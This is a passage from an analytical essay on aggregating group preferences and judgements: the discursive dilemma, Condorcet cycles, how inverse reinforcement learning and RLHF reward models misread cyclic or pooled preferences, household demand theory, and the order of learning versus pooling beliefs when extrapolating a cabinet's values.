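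| Rule | Decision on the barrier | What the cabinet gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on P and Q, then derive R | Build | Following the majority on R |
| Vote only on R | Don't build | An official view on P and Q |
| Accept only claims with more than two-thirds support | None | A complete set of answers |
| Let one minister decide | That minister's view | Equal treatment of members |
| Accept P, Q or R only if all agree, and otherwise deny it | Don't build | Equal treatment of a claim and its denial |

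Premise-based voting, the first of these rules, suits bodies that must give reasons for their decisions. It requires members to agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit warn that members may disagree about this. Suppose the environment minister has seen several barriers fail and is more confident that this one is a mistake than she is in any engineering forecast. She might start from "don't build" and conclude that the barrier wouldn't work. Pettit notes that a group can also reason backwards like this, by keeping its majority view on the conclusion and overruling the majority on one premise.

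Premise-based voting is also open to the strategic voting that Moen describes. The housing minister could stop the barrier by pretending to doubt that it would work. According to List, a voting rule prevents this tactic only if it decides each claim on the support for that claim alone and never counts extra support against a claim. Premise-based voting fails the first condition because it decides R on the support for other claims.

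Conclusion-based voting, the second rule in the table, follows the majority on the decision itself. But it leaves the cabinet with no agreed reasons to give parliament, and no recorded view on flood risk to guide it when the next town asks for help. This is also a problem for value extrapolation, because an adviser who wants to know whether the decision rested on a mistake has only the decision to examine.

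Supermajority rules avoid contradiction if the threshold is high enough. If more than two-thirds of a group accept each of three claims, at least one member must accept all three, and a consistent member can't do that when the claims conflict. More generally, if k is the size of the largest set of claims that conflict only when all are accepted together, the threshold must be above (k−1)/k. But in a cabinet of three, more than two-thirds means everyone, and the ministers aren't unanimous about anything. The town therefore stays as it is, which favors anyone who wanted no action. List suggests that bodies with a strong habit of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may accept this risk of stalemate.

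Relaxing Arrow's ordering condition has a similar result. Suppose a group that strictly prefers x to y and y to z must still strictly prefer x to z, but a group that is indifferent between x and y and between y and z need not be indifferent between x and z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, under Arrow's other conditions, every possible rule then has a fixed set of members who decide the outcome whenever they all agree, and each of whom can veto any strict preference of the group.

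Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that if a group drops equal treatment of members but keeps the rest of List and Pettit's requirements, the only possible procedure is a dictatorship. This rules out even moderate schemes, such as extra votes for the prime minister. A milder arrangement has to relax systematicity as well. For example, a chair could have the power to decide only when the majorities contradict one another, with the chair's decisions open to appeal.

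The last rule in the table is always consistent on this agenda, since ministers who all accept P and Q will all accept R too. But it is an odd way to form beliefs, because if one minister doubts that the flood risk is high, the cabinet would officially hold that the risk is not high.

A distance-based rule seeks a compromise by having the cabinet adopt the consistent set of answers with the fewest total differences from the ministers' answers. Here the three ministers' own sets of answers tie for the fewest differences. Each differs from the other two in four places in total, while answering no to everything would differ from the three ministers' answers in five.

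The other proposal is to take a further vote on which of the conflicting judgements to revise. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, observes that this vote can also produce a cycle. The cabinet could become consistent by agreeing to build, by denying that the risk is high, or by denying that a barrier would work. The three ministers' rankings of these options might follow the same pattern as their rankings of the barrier, relocation and compensation, which would produce another cycle.

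Flanagan's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Pettit's. We can ask a person what she intends, he argues, but we can identify a group's intention only by applying some rule to its members' attitudes. If the rule produces contradictions, we should conclude that the group isn't wholly rational, without supposing that it has a mind that rises above them. For an adviser, this would mean that some of a group's inconsistencies are part of its actual attitudes and don't conceal a more coherent view.

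### How often it happens

If three voters each rank A, B and C at random, the chance of a cycle is about 5.6%. Each voter can choose any of six rankings, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle needs a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Each majority takes at least two voters, so the three voters must hold at least six of these preferences between them. A consistent voter can hold at most two, so every voter must hold exactly two, and each must lack a different one. There are six ways to arrange this and another six for the cycle in the opposite direction, which makes 12 combinations out of 216. The chance rises to about 8.8% with very many voters, and it rises further with more options.

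The same calculation gives a higher figure for the barrier, about 9.4%. Each minister can consistently accept both premises, only P, only Q, or neither, so there are 64 combinations for the three ministers. The dilemma occurs in the six where one minister accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q.

But people's preferences aren't random. Most voters on the left or right would rather have a party of the centre than one from the opposite side. Few voters therefore rank the centre party last, whereas a cycle can arise only if a fair number of people rank each option last. Majority preferences can't form a cycle in the ideal case Duncan Black described in 1948, where all voters place the options along one line and like an option less the further it lies from their favourite point.

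A similar condition keeps majority judgements consistent. Suppose the housing minister also thought the barrier wouldn't work. The ministers would then line up from Finance, who accepts every claim, through Environment, who accepts only that the risk is high, to Housing, who accepts none. The majority agrees with Environment on every question, so the cabinet's judgements are consistent if hers are. Some theorists of democracy hope that discussion helps to line members up in this way.

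Elections seem to come close to Black's ideal. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, in which more than 400,000 people rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. They found that none of the 212 parliamentary elections and only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, had a cycle that left it without a winner. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those below the winner, and found cycles in five of 8,099.

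Even very close contests did not produce cycles. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only about 5% of respondents ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66, so a slightly different sample would have been very unlikely to reverse both.

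This is strong evidence about publics choosing between parties. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, whose members can write new options designed to split an existing majority. Budgets are a particular worry. If three ministers divide a fixed sum and each wants as much as possible for their own department, two of them can always take money from the third and share it, so a majority always prefers some other division, a problem voters don't face when they rate parties.

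The best-known evidence about legislatures comes from the political scientist William Riker. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voting can't reveal a will of the people, and he supported this with cases from the history of Congress. In one case, the House of Representatives considered a 1956 bill to help pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker thought the original bill would have passed, because Southern Democrats would have supported it. If so, the House's preferences formed a cycle, in which it preferred the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended bill. Riker also found a cycle in the 1846 dispute over the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken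 from Mexico.

Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) re-examines these cases and concludes that almost all the published examples of political cycles were mistaken. Mackie argues that Riker relied on speculation about what members preferred. Such speculation is hard to avoid with the school bill. The House never voted on the original bill against no bill, so we can only infer that a majority preferred the original. The vote for the amendment is also ambiguous, because members who wanted no bill had a reason to support a change that would turn Southern Democrats against the bill. If enough of them voted for the amendment for this reason while preferring the original bill to the amended one, there was no cycle.

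Mackie is right that Riker's evidence doesn't establish the cycles he claimed. But the missing vote also makes it hard to rule them out. Such gaps are common because a legislature needs only two votes to choose among three options. Party discipline probably makes cycles on the floor rarer. If one party has a majority and all its members vote according to a single ranking, the legislature's majority preferences will follow that ranking. But the party may still have had a cycle at the private meeting where it settled the ranking.

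### Flawless members

Individuals are inconsistent too, so this may not make groups special. Arbital's diner had cyclic preferences over pizza toppings. A single person can even produce a cycle in the same way as the ministers. Someone who compares three houses by price, size and distance from work, and always prefers the house that wins on two of the three, may find that each house loses to another.

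The house-hunter can notice her cycle and ask how much the extra bedroom matters to her compared with the longer commute. She can answer because both concerns are hers. The ministers can bargain, but none of them has the authority to say how much the others' concerns should count. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, makes a related point about conclusions that depend on the order of the questions. In an individual, this goes with some failure of perfect rationality, but it can happen in a group whose members are all perfectly rational. So an adviser who finds a contradiction in one person's views has found something for that person to correct, while a contradiction in a group's views may not be due to a mistake by any member.

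Better information can still help. The ministers disagree about whether the flood risk is high and whether a barrier would work, which are largely questions of fact. If they all learned the truth about both, they would give the same answers and the dilemma would disappear. But correcting only some of their mistakes can make the cabinet inconsistent. In the version where the housing minister accepts none of P, Q and R, the cabinet is consistent. Suppose an engineer then correctly convinces him that a barrier would work. He still opposes building one because he doesn't think the risk is high. But there is now a majority for Q as well as the existing majorities for P and against R, so the cabinet contradicts itself.

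The cycle over the barrier, relocation and compensation may be harder to resolve. Perhaps the finance minister cares most about long-term cost, the environment minister about the river, and the housing minister about letting people stay in their homes. Complete information about the three options might change their rankings, which could break the cycle or create a new one. It might also leave the rankings unchanged, because they may not contain any errors.

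## What goes wrong when a group's values are inferred from its choices?

An AI system could try to infer what a cabinet wants from its past decisions, even if the cabinet's majorities contradict one another. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, explain why this seems possible. They use a test of agency close to Dennett's, and one of their examples is a government that pursues the safety and well-being of its citizens. If we can work out what an agent will do from its goals and circumstances, we can also infer its goals from what it does. They add in a footnote that this can fail. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Preferences fit such a function only if they are complete, continuous and transitive, and transitivity rules out cycles. The cabinet's majority votes on the flooded town were not transitive, although each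 minister's ranking of the options was.

### Fitting utilities to one person

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer values from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores the results of actions, and the system searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. In the inverse version, the system is given the behaviour and searches for the reward function, on the assumption that the behaviour earns the highest possible total. If a taxi driver always takes the ring road, which is faster but longer, a reward for saving time explains this better than a reward for saving fuel.

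*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero to everything explains any behaviour, because it makes no choice worse than another. Researchers therefore add criteria for choosing among the candidates, such as how probable each one makes the observed behaviour.

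People also make mistakes, so most methods assume only that people choose better options more often. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its utility, u:

P(A rather than B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two utilities. If they are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A is one unit higher, the person chooses it 73% of the time, and if A is three units higher, 95% of the time. The learner looks for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable and treats whatever they fail to predict as noise. This is sensible for someone who orders tea on nine mornings and coffee on the tenth. The best fit puts tea about 2.2 units above coffee, and most people would agree that this person likes tea better.

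### A decisive cabinet that looks indifferent

Now suppose the data come from a cabinet that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two votes to one. To predict a decision well, the model has to give the winner a higher utility than the loser. But if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C by the sum of both gaps, and the model predicts the choice of C over A badly. The model fits the record best when it gives all three options the same utility. Each decision then has a probability of 50%, and the whole record has a probability of one in eight, or 12.5%. If we raise A's utility by one unit, the three probabilities become 73%, 50% and 27%, and the record's probability falls to 9.8%. Any other departure from equal utilities lowers it too. Equal utilities are also the best fit if the model is fitted to the nine individual votes instead of the three decisions.

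The learner's output therefore describes a cabinet that doesn't care which option it gets, although every vote was decisive and no minister was indifferent between any of the options. An assistant that relied on this output might choose compensation for a trivial reason, such as shorter forms, and two of the three ministers would then complain that they had wanted relocation.

An analyst can easily detect this error by checking how well the model fits, but not by looking only at the fitted utilities. Suppose the cabinet votes on each pair ten times and always decides the same way. An indifferent cabinet would produce such a record by chance less than once in a billion tries. The same applies to Arbital's diner, whose cyclic taste in pizza toppings would also look like indifference. The model fails on cycles whether they come from a person or a group, and Barbaro and Kurella's surveys suggest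 that publics choosing between parties rarely have cyclic preferences.

### A change of government

Elections cause a more common problem. Suppose a left-wing party governs for fifteen years and each year spends its spare money on railways rather than tax cuts. A right-wing party then governs for five years and does the opposite each year. The record contains fifteen choices of railways and five of tax cuts. The model fits this by placing railways about 1.1 units above tax cuts, which gives railways a 75% chance each year.

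Neither party had the inferred preference, which describes an agent that mildly favours railways and errs one year in four. If the system now serves the party of the right, it will classify every tax cut as a mistake, and a helper like Yudkowsky's, which corrects mistakes, would try to talk the government out of its own programme. The estimate also depends on how long each party stayed in office. Ten more years of tax cuts would erase the apparent preference for railways even if nobody had changed their mind.

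*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of problem hidden context, which includes anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the model learns from. One example in the paper is a group of raters whose preferences vary with the day of the week or the month of the year, while the model does not account for the date.

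If we give the model the date and let its utilities change over time, it can fit the record perfectly, with one set of utilities before the election and another after it. But this describes an agent that changed its mind, when only the ministers changed. Giving the model the name of the party in office would be more accurate. The model could then learn what each party wants and that the government does what the winning party wants. That describes a democracy well, but it no longer contains a single set of values that one could call the government's.

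### What couples buy

Economists faced the same problem long before AI researchers did. Their theory of demand describes one person with one utility function, but surveys usually record what a household buys. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what the purchases should look like if a household acts as one agent, and what they should look like if it contains two people with their own preferences. They assumed only that the two settle their differences efficiently, meaning that no other choice would have made one partner better off without making the other worse off.

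A single agent's purchases have a surprising symmetry. Suppose the price of petrol rises by a dollar a gallon, and a household gets just enough extra money to be no worse off. It may then buy a little more or less wine. If the price of wine rises by a dollar a gallon instead, with the same kind of compensation, the household's petrol purchases must change by the same number of gallons in the same direction, provided it maximises one utility function. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry, and it's a demanding test because few shoppers would have any idea that their purchases obeyed it.

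Two people may fail the test because a price can also change who has more say. If one partner drives a long way to work, expensive petrol may give him less say at home, and the couple may then buy less of the wine he likes. Expensive wine need not have a matching effect on petrol. But in the theory of two people, the balance of power is a single number, so prices can break the symmetry only by changing that number. The table of price effects must therefore be the sum of a symmetric table and a second table in which all rows are multiples of one row.

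Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. The purchases of people who lived alone were compatible with symmetry, but those of couples were not. The couples also failed a test of whether their purchases depended only on their total income, regardless of which partner received it. Yet their purchases were compatible with the conditions for two people who decide efficiently.

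This is better evidence about groups than the cabinet example, because the economists used the same test on individuals and the individuals passed. It doesn't prove that the couples bargained efficiently, since the conditions for two people are looser than symmetry and a false theory can pass a test on noisy data. Some households are also inefficient. In Burkina Faso, the economist Christopher Udry found that families put less labour and fertiliser into plots farmed by women than into similar plots farmed by men, so they could have grown more by moving some of both to the women's plots.

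*The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) describes another test, which needs no changes in price. It uses distribution factors, which affect the partners' power but not their preferences or budget. Examples might be the wife's share of the couple's income and a change in divorce law. Such factors should not affect what a single agent buys. If two people decide efficiently, the factors can affect what they buy, but every factor must change spending on different goods in the same proportions. Suppose a rise in the wife's share adds $6 to spending on children's clothes and takes $3 from spending on alcohol. If the new divorce law adds $2 to children's clothes, it must then take $1 from alcohol. With only one such factor there are no proportions to compare, so the two-person theory can't fail this test.

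One could try something similar on a coalition government. Suppose the finance ministry passes from one party to its partner, while revenue, public needs and the coalition's programme stay the same. If spending changes, one fixed utility function can't explain it. It would be hard to find a case where nothing else changed, since parties usually trade ministries after an election or a crisis.

### Finding the members in the total

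Economists have known for more than a century that one person's demand, observed over enough prices and incomes, reveals that person's preferences uniquely. Browning and colleagues explain that a household's demand does not generally reveal the preferences of each member, even when the members are treated as separate agents. Different combinations of the members' preferences and power can produce exactly the same purchases, so we couldn't tell them apart even with perfect data. These combinations can also have very different implications for how well off each member is, which makes any advice based on one of them unreliable.

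A longer record of the same kind doesn't help with this problem, as it would with noisy or scarce data, but some other kinds of evidence do. Household surveys often list men's and women's clothing separately, so economists can see roughly who consumed it. If the partners care about their own consumption and there are no shared goods, this can be enough to show how the division of the household's money changes with income and power. The equivalent for a government would be evidence about particular members, such as individual legislators' votes or budgets that one ministry controls.

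The larger the group, the less its members' consistency restricts its choices. In the theory of efficient households, each additional member allows one more independent departure from symmetry. In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied total excess demand in whole economies where every consumer has consistent preferences. Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want at given prices beyond what they already own. The total must vary continuously with prices and stay the same if all prices double. Its value, summed over all goods, must be zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, almost any pattern that meets these conditions could come from perfectly consistent consumers. These results allow for any mixture of tastes and possessions, however, and people in a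 real population may be similar enough that their total demand is more restricted.

### Pooled feedback

Chatbot developers make the economists' old assumption when they pool many people's comparisons and fit one utility function to them. In this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score answers with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, here the share of raters who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers. They assumed unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

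The reason is that in the best-fitting model, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always raises the expected number of wins, so the answer with more wins overall must have the higher score. In a perfect cycle, every option wins equally often and so gets the same score, which also explains why the cabinet looked indifferent.

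Suppose a welfare office is training a chatbot, and 100 raters compare three answers to a question about benefits: a short answer, a long answer with warnings, and a referral to a human adviser. Of these, 55 rank the short answer first, the long answer second, and the referral third. The other 45 rank the long answer first, the referral second, and the short answer third.

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to long | Preferred to referral | Sum |
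|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 110 |
| Long | 45% | – | 100% | 145 |
| Referral | 45% | 0% | – | 45 |

A majority of raters prefers the short answer to each of the others, but the long answer gets the highest score. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for the long answer, 0 for the short one and −0.99 for the referral. The model therefore predicts that 63% of raters would prefer the long answer to the short one, but only 45% do. If the developer had left out the referral, which is nobody's first choice, the short answer would have scored highest.

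The long answer is still a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank the short answer last. A developer might well decide to use a Borda count. But a developer who thinks the reward model measures what people want may not realise that it contains a voting rule.

But the raters may realise this. If the 55 who favour the short answer claim to prefer the referral to the long answer, the totals become 110 for the short answer, 100 for the referral and 90 for the long one, so the short answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport their preferences. Members of Moen's committees faced the same temptation.

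Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whose users come from rich families. These users would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from the other content and 20% lose twenty. The average effect is a loss of 3.2 units per user, but the comparisons show only that 80% prefer the other content. If people had rated each answer on a common numerical scale, an ordinary regression would have recovered the average, though Arrow's objection to such scales would apply too.

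As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected that the data mixed two standards. When they penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the model was much less likely to prefer answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. For a group, a wide range would be a useful warning of disagreement, but it wouldn't show how to resolve it. A single rater who cares about both helpfulness and harmlessness could also cause the same problem, so hidden context is not limited to groups.

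*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the criticism, arguing that every such training objective defines a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one. It says that pooled training inherits several failures from the Borda count, including missing an option that beats every other head to head. It also reports that Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig objected in 2024 to treating training as an election, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce an enormous variety of answers and changes as the feedback comes in. Developers don't compare every pair equally often, so the Borda result is best read as describing an ideal case. In practice, the choice of pairs may also affect the scores.

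### Keeping people separate

An earlier approach avoided pooling. In an assistance game, a robot tries to give a person what they want, but has to learn what that is from the person's actions. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues extended this to several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In the version they studied most closely, each person first chooses among several options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and receives the payoff. The robot infers what each person likes, then picks whatever gives the group the highest total payoff.

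The robot knows who chose what, and the rule for combining people's preferences is explicit. But that rule adds up different people's payoffs, so it needs a common scale for them, and people still have a motive to mislead the robot. Someone who mildly dislikes the option likely to win could act as if it were unbearable. Fickinger and colleagues pointed out that people who pretend to prefer an option they like less have to take it during the demonstration, and studied how far this discourages pretence. It might work well for coworkers teaching a robot how warm to keep the office, since each of them has to sit in the cold to pretend to like it. This deterrent is missing when a legislator votes for a bill she knows will fail, because she won't have to live under it.

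### Several value systems for one society

More recent work tries to learn several sets of values for one society. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people in a society largely agree on what a value such as comfort means, but differ in how much weight they give it. Its algorithm learns the shared meanings, then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members. The algorithm is designed to predict choices accurately while keeping the groups distinct.

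Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes that differed in journey time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. They assumed that travellers cared about time, money and comfort, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains.

| Model | Choices matched |
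|---|---|
| One set of weights for everyone | 80.7% |
| Two groups | 81.5% |
| Three groups | 84.5% |
| One unrestricted model for everyone | About 96% |

With three groups, about 262 people cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 mostly about time, and 38 mostly about cost. The groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers. The algorithm wasn't given anyone's reason for travelling, but business travellers were more than twice as common in the group that cared about time as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the group that cared about cost. The weight on comfort is harder to interpret because in 28% of cases neither route was clearly more comfortable under Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' definition, so the model could treat either one as more comfortable. They suspect that this is why the single set of weights relied on comfort alone.

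The unrestricted model had no named values and treated the travellers as a single agent, yet it matched far more of their choices than dividing them into three groups did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer their own method because the unrestricted model did not track time, cost or comfort in a recognisable way. But the comparison suggests that the single set of weights did badly mainly because it was too simple, and only partly because it ignored differences between people.

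A good fit doesn't show that the travellers shared one utility function. They chose between different pairs of trips, so two people with opposite tastes may never have contradicted each other in the data, and a flexible enough model could fit both. Governments also rarely face exactly the same choice twice, so a flexible model might fit a government's whole record very well even if the government had no consistent preferences.

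*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks that require a sequence of actions. The algorithm learns a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) for each group, and keeps asking people to compare examples of behaviour as it learns. The researchers tested it on two simulated societies whose values they had set. In one, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives above all else. In the other, 28 agents weighed reaching a destination by car against safety and comfort.

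On comparisons held back from training, the algorithm matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers'. The earlier method, which asked no further questions, matched 91.5% and 77.1%. The new algorithm usually found four groups of firefighters when there were five, and between four and six groups of drivers when there were fourteen. It also sometimes learned two sets of values that led to the same behaviour. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated people who answer every question and weigh their values by a fixed formula, as the method assumes, and real officials may do neither.

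Neither study covers how the group should reach a shared decision. The Swiss results describe three kinds of traveller, but a railway with one timetable can't follow three sets of weights. If it follows the largest group, it will prioritise comfort, as 68% of the travellers do. If it averages the weights, it may produce a timetable that nobody would have chosen. The second study gives each group its own policy, which works if each group can have its own car but not if everyone shares one fire brigade. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues addressed shared decisions with MaxMin-RLHF, a method that also sorts people into groups but then trains one system to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. That is one defensible rule among many, and the comparisons people provide don't show that they would accept it.

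The assumption that people agree on what each value means also seems more likely to hold for train travel than for politics. Most passengers agree that fewer changes are more comfortable, but parties that all claim to value fairness may disagree about whether a flat tax is fair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. If it fails, the algorithm may record a disagreement about what fairness means as a disagreement about how much it matters.

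All of these methods for separating people also require data on who made each choice. The Swiss survey recorded that, but a cabinet usually announces one decision and keeps its disagreements secret. A learner that sees only the announcements faces the same problem as an economist who sees only a household's total purchases. Many legislatures record how each member voted, but a member who follows the party line reveals what the party wanted and may reveal little about what she would have chosen herself.

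## Should the members be extrapolated, or the group itself?

Suppose an adviser has learned what each minister in a cabinet wants and believes. To extrapolate the cabinet's values, the adviser still has to decide where to start. There are at least three options:

- Extrapolating members first means working out what each minister would think with more knowledge and time, and then combining the results.
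- Extrapolating the group first means combining the ministers' present views into one, and then correcting and developing that view as if it belonged to a single person.
- Extrapolating the process means imagining the cabinet's own procedure, with its papers, committees, arguments and votes, run with better information and more time.

CEV mostly extrapolates members first, with an imagined social process added.

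### What it would mean for a cabinet to know more

The phrases "knew more" and "thought longer" are easy to apply to Lonnie and his glass of milk, but for the cabinet with the flooded town, their meaning depends on which procedure is used.

| Procedure | Knew more | Thought longer |
|---|---|---|
| Members first | Each minister learns the real flood risk and how similar barriers have performed | Each minister works through the arguments and examines his or her own motives |
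| Group first | The adviser adds these facts to the cabinet's combined position | The adviser works out what the position implies and removes any contradictions |
| Process | Better papers reach the officials and committees that would normally handle them | The cabinet holds more hearings, hears more objections and redrafts its plans before it votes |

Starting with the group loses information about how sure its members are of their views. A person who held the cabinet's contradictory majority views about the barrier would give up whichever one she was least sure of. The ministers could have told the adviser how sure they were of each view, but the adviser combined their votes first, which left this out.

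Extrapolating the process preserves this information, but someone has to decide which parts of the process to keep. Removing a deadline seems harmless, but removing party discipline is more questionable, because some people see party discipline as a distortion and others see it as the way a government keeps its promises to voters. An adviser who removes everything that looks like a distortion is designing a better cabinet rather than extrapolating this one. If the adviser removes nothing, the extra time may mostly help whoever gains from delay.

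The adviser also has to decide whether to idealise officials as private persons or in their roles, because the choice can change the cabinet's extrapolated wish. Suppose the finance minister ranks the barrier above relocation because her job is to limit long-term costs, but as a private citizen she would rather move the residents and restore the river. Her official ranking helps produce the cabinet's Condorcet cycle. If the adviser uses her private ranking instead, she and the environment minister both prefer relocation to the two alternatives, so relocation wins.

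Both options have problems. Nobody appointed the finance minister to follow her private taste in rivers, and a different minister would have a different taste. But to idealise her in her role, we need to know what the role is for, and people disagree about that, just as lawyers disagree about the purpose of a statute. And if a legislator believes she should vote as her constituents wish, we can't extrapolate her vote without extrapolating their wishes too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, makes a related point about voters. They propose that something should be decided rather than decide for themselves, so their votes are an even poorer guide to their preferences than ordinary choices are.

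### Learning before or after combining

The order of the steps can matter even if the ministers and the evidence are the same, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the finance minister puts the probability that the town will flood badly within ten years at 0.9, and the environment minister puts it at 0.1. Then both read a river survey whose results are nine times as likely if a bad flood is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies each minister's odds by nine.

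| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) | 0.988 (odds of 81 to 1) |
| Environment | 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) | 0.50 (even odds) |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.50 | 0.744 |

If the ministers learn the survey result first and we then average their probabilities, the cabinet's probability of a bad flood is about 0.74. If we average first, the cabinet starts at 0.50, and the survey result raises this to 0.90. Suppose a barrier is worth its cost only if the probability of a bad flood is above 0.8. The cabinet would then build it only if we average first.

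The results differ because the survey raises the environment minister's probability by 40 percentage points but the finance minister's by only 9, since she was already close to certain. Their average therefore rises by about 24 points, whereas the probability of a single person who starts at 0.50 rises by 40.

Geometric pooling, another way to combine probabilities, avoids this problem. It raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to one. For two equally weighted ministers and a yes-or-no question, the combined odds are the square root of the product of their odds. Before the survey, the combined odds are √(9 × 1/9) = 1, or a probability of 0.50. After it, they are √(81 × 1) = 9, or a probability of 0.90. Pooling first and then learning from the survey also gives 0.90.

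This works because both learning and geometric pooling multiply odds. If the survey multiplies every member's odds by nine, it multiplies the pooled odds by nine raised to the sum of the weights, which is nine when the weights add up to one. In 1964, the statistician Albert Madansky introduced the requirement that the order should not matter, under the name external Bayesianity. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a proof that geometric pooling is the only method that meets this requirement, among methods where, before any rescaling, the group's view of each possibility depends only on the members' probabilities for it.

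That doesn't make geometric pooling the right choice for every group. If one minister gives a flood a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, and no evidence can raise it. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) also disputes the requirement itself when members start from different beliefs, and proposes a weaker one that averaging can satisfy. This objection has some merit, because averaging before learning shifts weight towards the member who predicted better. The finance minister considered the survey's results much more likely than her colleague did. If the cabinet averages first and then learns, it reaches 0.90, which is the average of the ministers' new probabilities with a weight of 82% on hers and 18% on his. An adviser who averages with fixed weights after the survey doesn't make this shift.

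The same question arises when members contradict themselves. Suppose one minister gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and no flood 0.4, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. One way to repair such views is to scale both of a minister's numbers so that they add up to one. If we repair the ministers' views and then average them, the probability of a flood is about 0.42, but if we average first and then repair the result, it is 0.50. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that averaging gives the same answer in either order if the repair adds the same amount to each number, and that geometric pooling does so if the repair multiplies each number by the same factor.

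### When members know different things

So far both ministers have read the same survey, but in a real cabinet each department has information that the others lack. Suppose two ministers start at 0.5 and each reads a separate, independent survey that favours a flood nine to one. Both end up at 0.9, so averaging and geometric pooling both give the cabinet 0.9. But someone who had read both surveys would have odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99. Multiplying the ministers' odds gives the right answer in this case. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that geometric pooling is better suited to shared information and multiplicative pooling to separate information.

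Mongin gives a more extreme example, in which everybody agrees and the group should believe the opposite. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, and each puts the ball back. Neither sees the other's ball. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will expect the other to have drawn a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

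If a tenth of the balls are white, each person gives "odd" a probability of 0.9. Averaging and geometric pooling both keep the group at 0.9, although anyone who knew how the two people reached their answers would be certain of the truth. Mongin points out that the two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. This is a good reason to extrapolate the process, or at least to let the imagined members talk. An adviser who starts by combining the cabinet's current views may be unable to recover what each minister knew.

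### Adding up what the members want

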